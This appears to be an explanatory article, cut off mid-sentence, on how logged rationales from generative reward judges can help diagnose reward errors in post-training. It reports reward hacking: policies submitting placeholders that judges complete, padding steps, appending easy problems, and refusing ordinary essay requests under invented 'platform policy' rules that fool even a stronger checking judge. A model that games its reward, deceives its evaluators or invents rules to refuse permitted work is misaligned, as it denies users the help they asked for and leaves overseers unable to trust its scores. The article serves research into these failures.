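# Using Logged Reward Rationales to Diagnose Reward Errors During Post-Training

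## What a generative reward model writes down and what a training log keeps

Large language models get most of their knowledge from pre-training, in which they learn to predict the next word across a huge body of text. Post-training then shapes them into usable assistants. In much of post-training, a second model, called a reward model, scores the first model's answers, and an algorithm adjusts the first model to make high-scoring answers more likely. A classic reward model returns only a number. Since 2024, developers have also trained generative reward models, or judges, which are language models that typically write an assessment of an answer before giving a verdict.

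A training run can store that assessment, called the reward rationale, with every score. Someone who suspects that the reward favors the wrong answers could then read what the judge wrote about them. Few studies have directly tested whether reading rationales reveals errors that the scores alone would not.

### The training loop

The model in training is the policy. At each step the training program draws a batch of prompts, samples responses to them from the policy and sends these to the reward model. One sampled response, together with its prompt, is a rollout. The program then changes the policy's weights so that responses like the high-scoring ones become more probable. Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Reward Models*, give the usual objective, which in compact form is

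$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ a response from the policy $\pi$, and $r$ the reward. The second term measures how far the policy has drifted from a reference model, usually the policy before this stage, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that drift is penalized.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm for the update, samples a group of responses to the same prompt. According to Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, the manual page for an open-source training library, it converts each reward into an "advantage" by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If the reward model overrates all responses to a prompt by the same amount, subtracting the mean removes the error. But if it overrates only the responses that share some feature, the error remains,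 and the division can magnify it. For example, if seven of eight responses get a reward of 0.80 and the eighth gets an undeserved 0.85, the eighth has an advantage of about 2.5, the same as if its reward had been 1.0.

### Scalar reward models

A scalar reward model returns one number and no text. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, describe the standard construction: engineers take a language model, remove the layer that produces words and put in a layer that produces a single value. The training data are pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a label for the one that people preferred. Training minimizes the Bradley-Terry loss,

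$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)\right]$$

where $y_c$ is the preferred response, $y_r$ the other one, and $\sigma$ the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. In words: the gap between the two scores implies a probability that people prefer $y_c$, and the loss is large when that probability is low. Equal scores imply 50%. A gap of 2 in the right direction implies 88% and costs little; the same gap in the wrong direction implies 12% and costs a lot. Only gaps enter the formula, so a score of 3.1 means nothing by itself.

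The label records which response people preferred, but not why. If people tended to prefer longer answers because those answers were more complete, a model that rewards length fits the data about as well as one that rewards completeness, and both return a number. Zhang, Shi and colleagues object to scalar models because nobody can tell from the score whether the model tracks human values or a spurious correlation. Their remedy splits the score into weighted internal features.

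### Judges that write

By 2023, prompting an ordinary language model to grade answers was an established technique called "LLM-as-a-judge". Two papers from 2024 trained models specifically for grading. In August, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) trained models to check solutions to math problems by answering the question "Is the answer correct?" with Yes or No, in one variant after writing out a step-by-step check (*Generative Verifiers*). One of their problems involves a man who gets two streaming services that cost 10 dollars a month each, with 20% off for the bundle. The solution being graded treats 10 dollars as the price of both services and arrives at 8 dollars. A scalar model gave this solution 0.999 out of 1. The trained judge wrote a check that identified the faulty line, calculated the correct price of 16 dollars and ended in No. Its score, averaged over many such checks, was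 0.0015.

Mahan and colleagues followed in October with judges that compare two responses and finish by giving the letter of the better one. They found that an untuned Llama model with 8 billion parameters picked the preferred response 52% of the time on one dataset when it answered immediately, and 68% when it reasoned first and took a majority vote over repeated samples. They also print rationales, and even a trivial example is informative. Asked to name two ocean animals, one assistant names two and another names three. The trained judge prefers the first response because the question asked for two. The untuned judge credits the second with a "more comprehensive list", which is a doubtful reason given the question.

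By 2025 and 2026, such judges were being used in training. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, built one at the Chinese company DeepSeek that writes its own grading principles for a query, then a critique, then a score from 1 to 10 for each response. The company's technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes replacing scalar reward models, for tasks that no program can check, with a judge guided by rubrics (written lists of grading requirements, called criteria). The policy network itself acts as the judge, and training improves it at both jobs together. This makes the logs harder to interpret, because the judge changes between step 100 and step 1,000, and a rising score could mean that the responses improved or that the judge changed. In *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), on training research agents, a judge scores each criterion from 0 to 4.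 The weighted mean over the rubric makes up half of the total reward, and format, citations and search make up the rest. If a rubric has ten equally weighted criteria, a judge that gives full marks on one where the response deserved none adds 0.05 to the total, a small error that GRPO's normalization can amplify.

Not all generative reward models write rationales. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) trains its judges without written justifications and uses the model's confidence in the verdict as the reward. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) compared judges that reason in writing with judges that output only a verdict, on creative writing. The reasoning judges were more accurate on a fixed test set, but the verdict-only judges trained better policies in seven of eight matched settings, as rated by a larger judge model. The two kinds of judge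 also differed in training method, so the written reasoning may not be the cause. Still, a developer who cares only about the final policy could take this as a reason to omit rationales. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026), however, a judge trained for consistent rationales as well as correct verdicts produced a better policy than one trained on verdicts alone, with a gain of 7% on creative writing.

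### From text to number

Developers have several ways to turn a judge's output into the number the optimizer needs. The simplest is to parse the verdict by searching the text for the final score or letter. Developers then use the parsed verdicts in different ways. Raychev and colleagues have the judge compare each pair of responses in both orders, to cancel any preference for the one that comes first, and add up the two verdicts. They exclude pairs that sum to zero from the update. A verdict that the program cannot parse counts as zero, so a pair can be included with only one readable verdict.

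A second way is to sample several rationales for the same response and combine their verdicts. Liu and colleagues at DeepSeek sum the scores, which also gives finer gradations than a single score from 1 to 10. Zhang and colleagues average the probability of "Yes", by default over 32 rationales. A single rationale may therefore be a poor guide to the combined reward. In another of their examples, a solution contains an algebra slip. The printed rationale points out the slip and ends in "No", but the average probability of "Yes" is 0.438. Either a sizable share of the other rationales gave "Yes" a high probability, or many gave it a probability near one half.

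The third way uses probabilities that the judge computes but does not print. Before a language model emits a score, it assigns a probability to every score it could emit. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, whose judges grade from 0 to 9, use the expected score as the reward:

$$s = \sum_x x\, p(x)$$

where $x$ runs over the possible scores and $p(x)$ is the probability of each. They chose it because it separates responses more finely than whole numbers do. It can also differ from the score on the page. Suppose a judge puts 40% on a score of 8, 35% on 5 and 25% on 4. The score it is most likely to write is 8, but the expected score is 5.95. Somebody reading the log would find an 8 and an argument for an 8, while the policy learned from something close to a 6.

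The size of this gap depends on whether the judge reasons before scoring. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) measured the spread of the score probabilities with and without written reasoning. When GPT-4o graded single responses from 1 to 9 on one benchmark, the average standard deviation was about 0.8 points without reasoning and 0.3 with it. After the model has argued for one score, its probabilities concentrate around that score, so the written and expected scores move closer together. Some of that confidence is an artifact, because the probabilities are conditional on the one rationale the judge happened to write. Another sampled rationale might have argued for a 5 just as confidently. Wang, Zhang and Choi found that the narrower spread often made judges less accurate.

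### What survives in the log

Whether any of this text is kept after the training run depends on the software and its settings. In Hugging Face's library, the standard metrics include the mean and standard deviation of each reward, and a custom reward function has to return a list of numbers. A judge that runs inside such a function may write a page about every response, but that text is lost when the function returns unless the programmer passes it to an optional logging call that adds columns to the table of responses. *PRM-agent-rl-artifacts*, a public collection of logs from agent training, has a file for each optimizer step, with one line per rollout giving the prompt, response and reward. NVIDIA's *Rollout Collection* similarly defines a complete rollout record as the input, the policy's reasoning and tool calls, the output and "a verification score".

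Some tools can keep richer logs, but their default settings leave out much of the detail. According to Thinking Machines' *RL Training Outputs*, the company's training toolkit writes a file of summary numbers, a short record of every rollout, and full transcripts that include grading details. By default, it writes full transcripts for only four groups of rollouts per iteration. If those four are effectively random and a new trick appears in one group in a hundred, the transcripts will include it about four times in a hundred iterations. That may be enough to notice the trick, but it is far too few to tell when it began. For runs with verl, another open-source library, documentation from the logging company Weights & Biases describes a default that traces every sample but turns off the readable text of prompts and responses for speed.

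Training logs keep little of this text because there is so much of it. Liu and colleagues at Meta and Yale trained policies for up to 1,200 steps with a batch size of 1,024, so a full-length run needs more than a million judgments, each of which could be up to 4,096 tokens (word fragments) long. Nobody reads all of that. Researchers instead read a sample, search the text for a phrase, or ask another model to sort it.

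### One record and three kinds of error

The following record is invented. It has the fields that someone diagnosing a reward would want.

| Field | Content (invented) |
|---|---|
| Training step | 640 |
| Prompt | How long does cooked rice keep in the fridge? |
| Response | According to food safety experts, cooked rice keeps for three to four days. Cool it quickly and store it in a sealed container. |
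| Criterion | The answer cites a source that the reader can check. |
| Rationale | The response attributes its figure to food safety experts, so the reader knows where it comes from. The storage advice is clear and practical. This fully meets the criterion. |
| Verdict | 4 out of 4 |

The criterion's author wanted a source that a reader could look up, such as a named agency or a web page, but the judge accepted any attribution. This is a criterion misreading, in which the judge applies a criterion in a sense its author did not intend. A reader who sees the criterion and the rationale side by side can spot it in a few seconds.

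A single record cannot show whether the judge does this regularly. A systematic misjudgment is an error that a reward model repeats across many responses with a shared feature, so finding one requires counting. For example, an investigator might pull every rollout that appeals to unnamed experts and count how often the judge gave full marks. Misreading a criterion is only one possible cause, because a judge can understand the criterion and still overrate long answers or underrate blunt ones.

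In reward hacking, the policy's reward rises because the policy exploits a flaw in the reward, while the quality that the developers wanted stalls or falls. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), describes a gap between the true objective, which nobody can measure directly, and the proxy that training uses in its place. Optimization pushes the policy toward responses where the proxy is high and the true value is not. Suppose that one response in twenty mentions unnamed experts at step 100 and most do by step 640, while the share with a checkable source stays the same. The average score on this criterion will still have risen. The logged step number lets an investigator look for the onset, the step at which the hacking began by some stated rule, provided that the log also holds records from the early steps, when nothing seemed wrong.

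The same rollout can show all three errors, but they need different repairs. Rewording the criterion may fix a misreading, but it won't correct a bias toward long answers. A policy that has already learned to cite "experts" may also need retraining.

Without the criterion and the rationale, the record contains only a prompt, a response, a reward of 1.0 and a step number. An investigator who sorts such records by score will find many answers near the top that mention experts, but also many that mention sealed containers or are two sentences long. The investigator then has to guess which feature earned the reward and test the guess. The rationale immediately suggests a possible answer, though the investigator still has to decide how far to trust it.

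### Three questions about a rationale

Anyone with the response can check whether what a rationale states about it is true. The invented rice rationale passes, since the response does attribute its figure to food safety experts. It would fail if it said that the response names a government agency. A model can do this checking too. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), one prompt has a model compare a critique with the responses and rate its accuracy from 0 to 1. Another has a model compare the judge's critique with critiques by people, counting how many of the judge's points the people also made and how many of the people's points the judge also made. The second count matters because a rationale can be accurate and still leave out what was wrong with the response, as the rice rationale does when it fails to mention that the response names no source.

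A rationale can be true of the response and still not support the verdict. In the invented record, the response's appeal to unnamed experts doesn't justify full marks, because the criterion asks for a checkable source. On the judge's looser reading of the criterion, however, the argument is sound, so a reader who sees the rationale and the verdict but doesn't know what the criterion's author meant will find nothing wrong. The false rationale about a government agency, by contrast, is untrue of the response but would go a long way toward justifying the score if it were true. A correct verdict can also come with a rationale that misses the real reason for it, which is called spurious correctness. This would happen if the response had linked to an agency's page and the judge had given it 4 out of 4 but praised only the storage advice.

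The hardest thing to establish is whether the stated reasons caused the verdict. A rationale is faithful if it names the features that did. Suppose the response does link to an agency's page, and the judge writes that it does and awards a 4. The statement is true and supports the score. To test whether the link affected the score, one can remove only the link and have the judge score the response again. If the score is still 4, the link was probably not the reason for the first one. Two responses that differ in a single feature form a counterfactual pair. Testing faithfulness requires an experiment of this kind because the logged text looks the same whether or not the rationale is faithful.

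Both outcomes are possible because of how judges work. In the formula of Zhang and colleagues, the score is the probability of "Yes" given the problem, the solution and the rationale. The rationale comes first and can influence the verdict, but the verdict can also depend directly on features of the solution that the rationale never mentions.

Training often does little to close that gap. Liu and colleagues at DeepSeek reward their judge with +1 when its scores pick out the right response and −1 when they do not, whatever the critique contains. Zhang and colleagues kept only the machine-written rationales that ended in the correct verdict, but many of these were still poor, since a guess between Yes and No is right half the time. One of Mahan and colleagues' methods trains the judge on rationales that a model wrote after seeing the correct answer, so the rationales justify an answer the model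 was given. The DeepSeek team also tried putting the right answer into the judge's prompt while collecting training examples, but the judge sometimes took shortcuts in its critiques, especially on reasoning tasks.

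## A judge that supplied the missing answer itself

A judge that is given the right answer can also take shortcuts later, when it scores a policy. In *Debate as Reward*, Salimi, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter language model to propose research ideas. Each prompt was a research question drawn from a published machine learning paper and worded so as not to reveal the paper's method. The judge, a larger language model, received the question, the policy's idea and the paper's abstract. It wrote out its reasoning, then gave a reward of 1 if the idea matched the method in the abstract and 0 otherwise.

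During training, the policy learned to submit a placeholder such as "... your answer here ..." instead of an idea. The judge, which could see the abstract, wrote its own idea in its reasoning, compared that idea with the abstract, found a good match and gave a score of 1.

The published prompt for the policy contains a template with bracketed slots for the reasoning and the answer, so the policy may have first produced placeholders by copying it. The training algorithm would then have reinforced them. It compares the policy's responses in groups of eight. As long as all eight get 0, none has an advantage and the policy learns nothing. Once a single placeholder gets a 1, it has an advantage over the other seven responses, and placeholders become more likely. The published settings also set the penalty for drifting from the reference model to zero, so nothing in the objective pulled the policy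 back toward ordinary answers.

The average reward stayed near zero for about six epochs (passes through the training questions). It then rose sharply and settled near 1.0 by epoch 11.

### What the reward curve leaves open

Successful training on a hard task can produce much the same curve. When rewards are all or nothing, a policy has little to learn from until its first few successes, and progress can then be fast. The height of the curve should have raised suspicion here. Most research questions have many reasonable answers, so it would be very surprising if a policy named one particular paper's method almost every time. Response length is another warning sign that is easy to check. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a run that collapsed into empty openers such as "Solution", which a judge with the reference answer accepted, and responses shrank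 to under 30 tokens.

Salimi and colleagues found the exploit by manually inspecting training samples with a reward of 1. They don't say whether they read the judge's reasoning as well as the responses. Their explanation refers to what the judge wrote, which suggests that someone read it, but they print no rationale from the run and don't isolate what the rationales contributed.

Anyone who opened a rollout from epoch 11 and saw "... your answer here ..." next to a reward of 1 would know that the reward was broken, though earlier, when the exploit was rare, they would have had to read many more rollouts to find one. They still wouldn't know the cause from the responses alone. The program might have been giving a 1 whenever it failed to parse a verdict, or sending the judge the abstract instead of the idea, or the judge might have been accepting anything short. A rationale that praises a detailed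 idea nobody submitted rules out most of these explanations and suggests a fix, which is to tell the judge not to complete missing answers.

### Checking a rationale against the response

A similar collapse provides a rationale of this kind. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Data and Reward Design for Scientific Reasoning in Large Language Models*, trained a policy on open-ended science questions. A judge compared the policy's final answer with a reference answer. The prompt template used the word ANSWER to mark where the final answer should go. In an early experiment, the policy collapsed in less than one epoch into submitting the word ANSWER itself.

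One question asked what the nauplius larva, an early stage of many crustaceans, does in the life cycle. The policy's final answer was "$ANSWER". The judge listed the reference answer's key points, which were dispersal, feeding and growth, and development. It then wrote "The candidate answer is:" followed by a fluent sentence, in quotation marks, about a larval stage that allows for dispersal, feeding and growth. The policy had written nothing like this sentence, but the judge marked its answer correct.

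Investigators could routinely check whether a rationale's statements about the response are true, as with the rice rationale, although neither team reports doing so. They would look in the response for each of these statements, leaving aside statements about the reference answer. Where the rationale quotes the response, a program can search for the quoted words, and that search alone would have caught the error in the larva example. Paraphrases need a person or another model to check them. That model should see only the response and the statement, because if it also sees the reference answer, it might supply the missing answer itself, as the judge did.

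A sound rationale passes this check. Salimi and colleagues print a condensed discussion from their repaired judge about an idea for estimating mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another. The judge's praise for the use of normalizing flows, which build complicated probability distributions out of simple ones, is accurate because the idea does propose them. Its criticism that the idea lacks the abstract's theoretical guarantee is also accurate.

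The check can find cases where the judge invented an answer, but not cases where it graded too leniently. Chen and colleagues added a line telling their judge to check that the answer was "complete and meaningful". They report that this fixed the placeholder problem, but the judge still made other mistakes. In one case the reference answer listed anemia, blood loss, chronic diseases and hemolysis. The policy named iron deficiency anemia, a vitamin deficiency and bone marrow disorders. The researchers counted this as covering one of the four items, but the judge gave it a score of 1. A policy trained with this kind of judge scored 42.7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, down from 47.5% before the training.

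### The repaired judge and its perfect score

Salimi and colleagues say they fixed the exploit by modifying the judge. The final judge has three agents, all running on the same language model with different prompts. Two Analysts break the abstract and the idea into components, compare them and comment on each other's views. An Evaluator then reads the discussion and gives the 0 or 1.

They tested their judges on 177 triples, each containing a research question, an abstract and a generated idea. The ideas came from several training runs and included hacked samples. Seven experts labeled each triple by majority vote. Precision is the share of the judge's 1s that the experts agreed with, and recall is the share of true matches to which the judge gave a 1. The published precision, recall and accuracy imply that about 55 of the 177 ideas were true matches, so the percentages can be converted into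 rough counts of verdicts.

| Judge | Precision | Recall | Deserved 1s (estimate) | Undeserved 1s (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single call | 0.85 | 0.49 | 27 | 5 |
| Three Analysts and an Evaluator | 0.962 | 0.372 | 20 | 1 |
| Two Analysts and an Evaluator (final) | 1.00 | 0.30 | 17 | 0 |

The perfect score is less impressive than it looks, because Salimi and colleagues used the same 177 triples to design the judge. They tried more than 50 prompts and 13 combinations of agents, retested every change on those triples, and report no separate test set. With so many candidates, some will do well partly by luck. They seem to have chosen two Analysts over three because of a difference of about one undeserved reward.

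The sample is also small. Even on fresh triples, 17 correct verdicts out of 17 would be compatible with a true precision as low as about 84% at the 95% confidence level. Salimi and colleagues ran each judge five times on the same triples, so the repeats measure how consistent the judge is, not how it would handle new ideas.

Precision also depends on what share of the ideas are true matches. Nearly a third of the triples in the test were, but early in training there may be hardly any. A judge that wrongly accepts 1% of bad ideas would still have a fair chance of making no mistakes on the roughly 122 bad ideas in the test. If that judge accepts 30% of true matches, and only one idea in a hundred is a true match, fewer than a quarter of its 1s will be correct.

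It is also unclear which change stopped the placeholders. The Analysts' prompt includes an instruction to end the discussion if the text is just a placeholder, and not to create an idea themselves. The experience of Chen and colleagues suggests that a single judge with the same instruction might have done as well on this exploit. Salimi and colleagues argue that better prompts are not enough, because a judge with only one Analyst reached a precision of 0.906. But that figure covers all kinds of ideas, and they don't report one for placeholders alone.

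The trained policy provides better evidence that the repair worked. On 30 research questions contributed by PhD candidates, experts gave its ideas an average of 3.43 out of 5 for novelty and 3.38 for effectiveness, compared with 2.83 and 2.93 for the untrained model. The trained policy had the advantage of choosing its best idea out of ten, but a policy that submitted placeholders could not have received these ratings.

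The final judge has lower recall, rejecting about seven in ten true matches. Salimi and colleagues accept this tradeoff because they consider undeserved rewards more harmful than missed ones. Reading only the samples with a reward of 1, which is how they found the placeholders, would miss these errors. The rationales logged with the zero rewards might show what the judge treated as missing.

### Exploits that leave the rationale true

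A policy can also exploit a judge that describes the response correctly. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) trained a policy on math problems using judges that had no reference answer. One judge gave only a final Yes or No. Another first marked each step of the solution as correct or incorrect, and a third also wrote an explanation for each step. In the simplest setup, a final Yes earned a reward of 1.

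Without rules on the format of a solution, the policy learned to attempt the problem and then append an easier, unrelated one. One problem was to find how many minutes a woman's morning walk takes, including a stop at a coffee shop. The correct answer was 204, but the policy answered 2.5, then correctly multiplied a small matrix by −1/2 and repeated the exercise. This response received a reward of 1.0. Accuracy on test problems with known answers fell to near zero.

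Written explanations did not prevent the exploit. With both of the judges that marked steps, the reward reached 1.0 within 50 to 100 training steps, whether or not the judge explained itself. With the verdict-only judge, training went smoothly until about step 400 and then collapsed. Rahman and colleagues identified the trick from the policy's outputs, and they include none of the judge's explanations of these solutions. They believe the judge was grading the appended exercise. If so, its explanation would presumably have discussed the matrix and ignored the walk, which a reader could spot at once. But the explanation would pass the earlier check, because the response does contain the matrix. To catch this exploit, a reader would also need to check whether the explanation is about the problem in the prompt.

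The fix was to give a solution no reward unless it had exactly one answer field and one boxed result, with no text after the answer. With that rule, a policy trained on rewards from the judge that wrote explanations averaged 47.4% on six math benchmarks. A policy rewarded for matching the known answers averaged 43.9%.

Two other exploits came from the formulas that turned the judge's step marks into a reward. One formula was

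$$r = 0.4\,\frac{k}{n} + 0.6\,y$$

where $n$ is the number of steps, $k$ the number that the judge marks correct, and $y$ is 1 for a final Yes and 0 for a No. Suppose a solution fails and has three wrong steps out of ten. It earns 0.28. If the policy adds 20 trivial but correct steps, the same failed solution earns 0.36. Rahman and colleagues call this step inflation. In their example, the policy solves a problem about number bases in 19 steps at training step 80 and in 39 steps at training step 270, with the same answer. The longer version spends whole steps on remarks such as that the notation represents a number in base $b$.

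The judge can be right about every one of those steps. Its rationale would be long and dull, which hints at the problem, but the fraction $k/n$ is the reason padding raises the reward. Rationales could show more in another setup, selective advantage, which was meant to avoid rewarding wrong steps in successful solutions and penalizing correct steps in failed ones. The policy inflated its solutions there too, and the judge began to overlook errors in them. Someone comparing the rationales with the solutions could find those errors.

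The opposite exploit, step reduction, appeared under a formula that gave each step a reward of $+1/K$ if correct and $-1/K$ if not, where $K$ is the number of steps. The policy put its entire solution into one step. This can score higher because the formula subtracts the average step reward $\mu$ from each step's reward before adding them up. Ten correct steps at 0.1 each and a single correct step both have rewards totaling 1.0, but after the subtraction, the totals at the start of the solution are $1 - 10\mu$ and $1 - \mu$. If $\mu$ is 0.05, these are 0.5 and 0.95, before both are divided by the same standard deviation.

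The judge still tried to split the single block into several steps and usually marked the first one correct, so the policy kept receiving a positive signal. A rationale could describe that first step accurately without revealing that the formula counted the whole solution as one step. Rahman and colleagues show both step exploits by plotting the average number of steps alongside the training reward, which requires no text from the judge.

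## Reasoning judges that accepted invented policies

Rahman and colleagues had the correct answers to their math problems, so they could tell that their policies had gone wrong. Essays and advice have no answer key, so researchers often track progress on them with a second, stronger judge. In March 2026, Liu and colleagues at Meta and Yale, who used expected scores as rewards, published a controlled experiment with such a judge. The judge ended up giving high scores to a policy that refused users' requests.

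### One reference judge and two kinds of training judge

The stronger judge, which served as the reference, was OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. It scored responses from 0 to 9. Liu and colleagues treated these scores as ground truth and used them to train smaller judges from the Qwen3 family, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Some of these learned to output only a score. Others first learned to imitate the reference judge's written reasoning, then were trained with reinforcement learning to match its scores. The researchers used both kinds of judge to train three policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters for up to 1,200 steps. The reference judge scored the policies' test responses during training, but these scores were not used in the reward.

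With score-only judges, most policies eventually got the maximum score of 9 from the judge that trained them, while their scores from the reference judge collapsed. Larger score-only judges merely delayed the collapse, and penalizing the policy for drifting from its starting point did not prevent it. With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the reference judge's scores also rose, slowly until somewhere between steps 700 and 1,000 and then much faster.

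Based on these curves alone, written reasoning seems to prevent reward hacking. The difference was hard to predict from the judges' accuracy before policy training. Liu and colleagues measured each judge's agreement with the reference judge on a fixed set of responses, using a score that corrects for chance and equals 100 for perfect agreement.

| Training judge | Agreement with reference judge | Policies' later scores from reference judge |
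|---|---|---|
| Score only, 14B | 87.8 | Collapsed |
| Score only, 14B, given rubrics written by the reference judge | 89.7 | Collapsed |
| Reasoning, 8B, reinforcement learning only | 86.0 | Collapsed |
| Reasoning, 4B, imitation and reinforcement learning | 85.9 | Rose |
| Reasoning, 8B, imitation and reinforcement learning | 89.3 | Rose |

The usual comparison is between the best plain score-only judge, with agreement of 87.8, and the best reasoning judge, with 89.3, and these are already close. The other rows are more informative, because the judge with the highest agreement of all produced policies that collapsed, and the policies from two reasoning judges with almost identical agreement, 86.0 and 85.9, had opposite outcomes.

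Writing out reasoning before scoring was therefore not enough. The judges whose policies kept scoring higher had also learned to reason at length like the reference judge. When judges were trained on short reasoning, averaging 43 tokens instead of 982, the reference judge gave their policies lower scores. Liu and colleagues conclude that detailed supervision of a judge's reasoning may be essential. Another possible explanation is that a judge that imitates the reference judge's reasoning also picks up its weaknesses, so a policy that learns to fool one can fool both. The experiment doesn't separate the two explanations, but what the policy had learned fits the second one well.

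### What the policy had learned

Liu and colleagues found this out by reading the policy's outputs. Their main example is a Llama 3.1 policy trained with the 4B reasoning judge. At step 1,100, a user asked for at least 350 words on which habits to change to become successful. The policy refused, saying that "platform policy" did not allow it to write essays. It then printed a line that looked like the end of the response. Below that, it praised its own refusal and listed invented rules that banned exactly what the user had requested. The researchers inspected more than 100 outputs by hand and found this strategy throughout.

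The trick also worked on a judge that was not used in training. Arena-Hard-V2 is a public benchmark in which a language model, here GPT-4.1, compares each response with one from a baseline system. The policy scored 89.6% on creative writing, slightly above DeepSeek-R1 and below OpenAI's o3. It scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's harder prompts, and policies that started from the other two models did worse. But another Llama policy, trained with a reasoning judge that compared pairs of responses, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the harder prompts.

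By this point, the policy had excellent scores on the training reward, the reference judge and a respected benchmark, all of which came from language models. The sudden improvement after step 700 might have made someone suspicious, but, as with the placeholder run, real progress could have looked the same.

### Reading two judgments

The researchers diagnosed the hacking from responses, so the experiment does not test diagnosis from rationales. But they print two judgments in full, one from gpt-oss-120b and one from GPT-4.1. Both models served as evaluators, and neither judgment was used as a reward. The judgments can still show what a stored rationale might look like when a policy has deceived the judge.

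The gpt-oss-120b judgment on the request for 350 words on habits repeats the request correctly, but then states as fact that the policy disallows such an essay. It quotes the refusal, calls it correct, notes that there is no adversarial content, and gives a score of 9. Its summary, that the response "correctly refused the request, gave a clear reason, and offered alternatives", matches the response's own description of itself almost word for word.

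Someone who read only this judgment would probably accept it, because a polite refusal would deserve a high score if the rules did forbid essays. Checking the rationale against the response exposes a judge that invents an answer, but it is little help here because the response does contain a refusal and a set of rules. The judge is mistaken about who wrote the rules, and to find that mistake a reader has to check the prompt and the judge's instructions, neither of which contains any rules.

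So a reader could also check whether each rule or requirement that a rationale relies on came from the user, the developer or the response itself. A program could do this roughly by flagging requirements that appear in the response but not in anything the user or developer wrote. It could also flag praise that appears in both the rationale and the response, as in the summary above. Liu and colleagues don't report trying either.

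The judgment quotes the refusal but doesn't mention the false ending, the self-praise or the long list of rules, which together make up most of the response. The judge seems to have treated everything below the false ending as background information. A reader who compared the judgment with the full response would notice these omissions.

GPT-4.1's judgment of one response shows the mistake more clearly. A user asked for a Python script that saves a screenshot from a video every ten seconds. The policy wrote a short script, then restated the request with added requirements. The answer now had to have two particular headings, name two software packages in a fixed phrase, use exactly the code the policy had just written, and end with the word "done". The policy met all of these requirements, then printed dozens of lines announcing that the text, the session or the conversation was over.

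GPT-4.1 listed the additions under the title "User Requirements". The other response was a script with explanations and usage instructions. GPT-4.1 faulted it for lacking the headings, using a different package and not ending in "done", and judged the policy's response significantly better.

Anyone who also has the user's one-sentence request can see that the list is wrong. In that case the list is more useful than a bare score, which would not have singled out the invented requirements from the response's many odd features. Without the request, the list is worse than no explanation, because a reader would conclude that the other system had ignored clear instructions.

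The judgment also contains an error that a reader could catch from the response alone. GPT-4.1 wrote that the winning response included no extra information, but the response ran to several pages, mostly repetition. GPT-4.1 also didn't mention that the response contradicted itself by listing two packages to install and then stating that only Python's standard library was needed.

Developers might detect the deception more easily from a large log than from a single record. One rationale that mentions a rule against essays is unremarkable, but hundreds that cite rules against ordinary requests would look strange to developers who had never written such rules. Searching the rationales for words like "forbidden" would take minutes. Whether this search would have worked here depends on what the 4B judge wrote during training, and the researchers include none of that text in the paper.

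### Would a stronger judge have noticed?

The obvious safeguard, having a stronger judge check the responses that the training judge likes, failed in this experiment. The stronger judge was about 30 times the size of the 4B judge, and OpenAI had trained it with attention to prompt injection, where instructions are hidden in text that a model is supposed to process as data. Its prompt marked where the response began and ended, and told it to treat responses crafted to get a high score as very poor. Liu and colleagues had written those rules after seeing adversarial outputs in preliminary runs. They then varied the prompt's format, content and structure and added rules aimed at this trick, but the judge still failed to detect it. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, describes the result as reasoning judges moving the hacking to the reference judge.

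In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a panel of stronger judges exposed hacking. Models trained with GPT-4o-mini as the judge got sharply rising rewards on medical and science questions, but the panel found much less improvement. gpt-oss-120b, which was fooled in the Meta and Yale experiment, was a fairly good judge in this one. Training with it led to less hacking, though the panel still rejected some of the newly credited criteria throughout training.

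*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) also found that stronger judges are harder to exploit. The judges answered Yes or No to whether a math solution was correct, without seeing the right answer. When a 0.5B policy trained against a 1.5B judge, the share of its wrong answers that the judge accepted rose from 45% to 99%. Against a 7B judge from the same family, it rose from 16% to 47%. Policies learned to exploit every judge in the experiment, and their accuracy on new problems barely improved under any of them.

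These results are compatible. A stronger judge can catch mistakes that only the weaker judge makes, but it is much less useful for mistakes they share. Training changes a policy until its judge accepts its responses. If that judge has learned to reason like the stronger one, the tricks the policy learns are likely to work on both.

Training against one judge can also produce errors that fool unrelated judges. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters answer grade-school math problems and judge its own answers. Zhou deliberately kept its accuracy low by making it answer without extended reasoning. Training on its own verdicts raised the share of answers it accepted from 72% to 94%, while its accuracy stayed at about 20%. Zhou then showed the wrong answers to other judges:

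| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 48% | 57% |
| Qwen3, 14B | 57% | 77% |
| Gemma 3, 12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3 4B, Llama and Gemma, all three agreeing | 44% | 55% |

Using the three-judge panel as the reward raised the panel's acceptance of wrong answers from 41% to 73%, as the policy learned to satisfy all three judges at once. A 14B judge that was not part of the reward also accepted wrong answers more often.

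A change of procedure did far more than a change of judge. When the prompt told the judge to recompute the solution and reject it if uncertain, it still accepted 72% of the wrong answers. When the judge had to write down its own answer before making any comparison, it accepted 1.2%. Zhou gives a simple bound for a judge whose own answer is independent of the one it is grading. Such a judge accepts a wrong answer only when it makes the same mistake itself, so

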